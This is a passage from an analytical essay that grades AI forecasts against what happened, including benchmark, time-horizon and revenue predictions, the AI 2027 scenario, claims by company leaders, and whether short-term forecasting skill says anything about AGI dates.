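The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record score from 2% to about 24%. Respondents who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast about 30% below the eventual result. Those who answered afterwards overreacted, with a median about 10% above it. The two errors roughly cancelled out in the combined forecast.

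Forecasts of revenue were the least accurate, partly because the survey gave respondents a starting figure for OpenAI that was months out of date. Many respondents also assumed two- to threefold growth, while revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI estimates that with that assumption, even the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have led to forecasts of only about $19 billion.

The benchmark forecasts also proved wrong in 2026. In his August 2025 LEAP forecast, Todd predicted that the best models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests.

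Todd's explanations for his errors probably apply to many other forecasters. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On a test where progress follows an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so doubling a low score is a sign of rapid progress even if the gain is only two points.

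A question about METR's time horizon shows the first mistake in numbers. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The expert figure implies a doubling time of

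$$\frac{8.4 \text{ months}}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)} \approx 7.1 \text{ months}$$

which is almost exactly METR's long-run trend for 2019 to 2025. The four-month doubling seen since 2024 would have given about 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had even closed, METR published a horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That passed the public's figure and nearly matched the other two with almost eight months to spare. Todd, who dates the three-hour mark to April, had predicted six hours and still thought in October that this was on track.

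Revenue again exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd may have overcorrected on revenue, since his median forecast for all frontier companies is $225 billion by the end of the year.

He counts five formal forecasts of his own. Three fell within his stated range or seem likely to, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. The sample is small and he graded it himself, but LEAP's other members mostly predicted slower progress than he did on the same questions.

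### How *AI 2027* has held up

The scenario *AI 2027* made more checkable predictions than most forecasts, and its writers have graded it repeatedly. For each numerical prediction, they compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If AI takes twelve months to reach a level it was predicted to reach in nine, it is progressing at 75% of the predicted pace.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they added a note raising the figure to roughly 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75%, the world would have covered twelve months of the scenario in the sixteen months between its publication and August 2026.

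Some of the rise from 65% comes from a change in the grading. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo had dropped the older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. In one of these, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85%, but it reached only 74.5%. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave 58–66%.

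The time-horizon prediction is hard to grade because the curve the group published in 2025 contained an error. The 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model at the scenario's speed. The 0.66 figure is the fairer score for the forecast as published, because readers saw that curve, while 1.04 is more informative about the model behind it.

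The scenario underestimated revenue. For 2025, it predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion. For September 2026, it predicted $38 billion a year, but Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion, according to Todd. Company valuations reached the predicted levels about four months late.

AI 2027 described 2025 well. It predicted that coding agents would start to change programmers' work and that personal assistants able to order a meal would struggle to find users, and both happened. Its predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, China's government had by then merged the country's AI projects and given priority to acquiring chips for them, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign of that. They call their prediction about AI's prominence in public opinion their biggest numerical error, though they suspect they chose a poor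 survey question to measure it.

The group uses the grades to forecast, stretching the rest of the scenario by the same factor. At 75% of the predicted pace, an AI able to replace a company's whole programming staff would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This assumes that the ratio stays constant, which it hasn't so far. In November the group estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that progress was about five months ahead of the scenario. That estimate is of how much AI speeds up research, the measure on which Lifland and colleagues had judged progress to be furthest behind the scenario in August. Either something changed abruptly in the autumn or one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

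### Company leaders

Company leaders have the opposite record from most forecasters. Their boldest dated claims have generally come due too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs prominent predictions and has two AI models check its verdicts, had settled five by September. It marked all three from company heads as missed:

- Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
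- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of it.

The only hit was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025.

Three misses out of three is less damning than it sounds, because the site logs what it calls the loudest predictions, and those tend to be extreme. Amodei's claim looks premature by a year or so, at least within his own industry, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. Altman's is harder to judge, because companies did put agents to work in 2025 and people disagree about whether that counts as joining the workforce.

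Musk has mostly pushed his forecast back. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares two of his statements. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year" (2025). In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The two claims differ slightly, but the predicted date slipped by 24 months in the 28 months between them. If it keeps slipping at that rate, the predicted date will not arrive until about the end of 2035.

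Critics' claims should be checked in the same way. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few people to predict what AI would soon do in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about that forecast, though he had been right about Musk's 2025 date. A record of only the claims that one side likes to remember would leave out one of these results.

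Todd's assessment of the leaders is more favorable than their record in the ledger. Looking back over 18 months, he finds that they were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and that assuming their six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months would have worked well. By comparison, the LEAP panel's 2025 forecasts fell "far short" of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, and on the questions that have since come due, the panel usually expected slower progress than occurred.

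Todd's rule comes from claims about the next few months, when companies already have the next model in training and know roughly what it can do. Nobody has comparable information about 2030, so the rule may not hold for longer forecasts. In January 2026 Amodei said a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be one to two years away. If the rule did apply, allowing up to three times as long would give a range from early 2027 to early 2032.

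### Whether people with early dates forecast better

If people who expect human-level AI soon understand the technology better than others, they should also be better at predicting next year's test scores. Epoch AI checked this by splitting respondents to the 2025 survey into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, and comparing their accuracy on the five benchmarks.

The later group did slightly better, with an average score of 0.059 compared with −0.014. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a difference at least that large 39% of the time.

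Neither group probably had a real advantage that year. People with early dates had predicted higher scores, which presumably helped them on Cybench and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. The test also had little power to detect a difference, because it covered only five benchmarks, which tend to rise together, and few of the respondents were outright sceptics.

The other evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that people who expected more from AI made better forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave higher probabilities to rapid progress than the superforecasters did, and were less wrong. In 2026, a forecaster with Todd's views would have beaten the typical LEAP member on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon, and *AI 2027* came closer on several measures than forecasts that sounded more sober. But all of this evidence comes from a few years of fast progress,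 when anyone who habitually guesses high will look skilled. Separating skill from habit would require seeing who forecasts well in a slow year, and there hasn't been one recently.

### From milestones to superintelligence

Even a forecaster with a good short-term record may have little idea when superintelligence will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their views on existential risks this century and found correlations close to zero. The comparison covered risks rather than dates for AI, but it is the closest anyone has come to testing whether short-term forecasting skill carries over to such long-range questions.

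Ajeya Cotra's record shows that someone can forecast well a year ahead and still make errors in a long-range forecast. She finished third of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey, but later data showed that her 2020 model of transformative AI had assumed that algorithms improve far more slowly than they do. Predicting a benchmark a year ahead mostly means extending a line by a small amount, whereas a modest error in the slope compounds over a thirty-year forecast.

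Metaculus has a similar problem. Its members beat simple formulas on short-term questions, yet their date for a modest form of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then moved later by perhaps 15 years, and earlier again in the spring of 2022. Alexander reports that most commenters attributed the 2022 change to PaLM, a Google language model that did better than GPT-3 mainly because Google had trained it with more computing power. One forecaster explained that the result had been predictable from the scaling laws but still removed some doubt that they would hold. That is a good reason for a small revision, but hardly for one of a decade or more.

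The questions that forecasters can score are also unrepresentative. A benchmark produces a number on a known date, which makes it both a good forecasting question and a good training target for companies. Questions about society are harder to settle. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how persuasive its models were, but OpenAI dropped the category before the question could be settled. Benchmarks can change too, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks halfway through the year.

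The social effects of AI that people have managed to score have often lagged behind its abilities. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That rise refutes a forecast about jobs, but Hinton's reason was about ability, and a machine could read scans better than a radiologist for years before any hospital cut its staff. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. However, forecasters have underestimated AI revenue year after year, so customers evidently find the models useful sooner than the lag in other effects would suggest.

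Forecasts of future dates add a further bias. Until 2054, a forecast of 2054 can be shown to be too late but not too early. The list of milestones that AI reached decades ahead of schedule will therefore grow, while nobody can yet identify the tasks that will arrive decades late. Levermore's method avoids this problem by also counting tasks that have not happened, and it showed no overall bias in the 2016 survey. As far as the published gradings show, nobody has applied it to the later rounds.

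Correcting the long-range dates for the recent errors would give very different results depending on which error is used. Todd forecast that models would take a little over five years to reach about 97% on FrontierMath, and they reached 94% in just over one. The LEAP experts' unconditional forecast puts AGI in 2057, about 31 years away. Dividing that wait by roughly five would move the date to around 2032. The 2016 researchers expected laundry folding to take five and a half years, and it has taken at least ten. Lengthening the AGI wait by the same proportion would push the date past 2080.

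The choice between those corrections depends on what superintelligence requires. If it requires $n$ separate abilities, it arrives only when the last of them does:

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n)$$

Suppose three abilities are expected to take 5, 10 and 20 years. If the first arrives after one year, having all three is still expected to take 20. On this view, AI's surprisingly strong results in mathematics are weak evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, because mathematics was never going to be the last ability AI gained. Progress in folding laundry doesn't matter much either, since superintelligence concerns cognitive work. The date depends on how fast AI is gaining judgement on messy problems, and forecasters have barely begun to ask scorable questions about that.

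But the formula treats the abilities as independent. AI has beaten the forecasts by the most in mathematics and programming, which make up much of AI research. If systems that are good at both can find ways to train the missing abilities, an early $T_1$ brings the later ones forward too, and the surprises of the past two years should make the date a good deal earlier. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is some evidence that this has begun.

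In 2023, Alexander warned against correcting forecasts for a suspected bias. People who think forecasters fall for hype move the dates later, while people who think forecasters favor the status quo move them earlier, and both replace hundreds of considered guesses with a hunch. His advice was sound when the direction of the error was unknown. It no longer holds for benchmarks, where the direction is now known, and a forecaster who still averages the old and new trends is repeating a mistake that Todd and others have documented. The direction remains unknown for superintelligence, so his warning still applies there.

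One question in the 2022 tournament comes close to testing a date for AGI. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the domain experts gave 9%.
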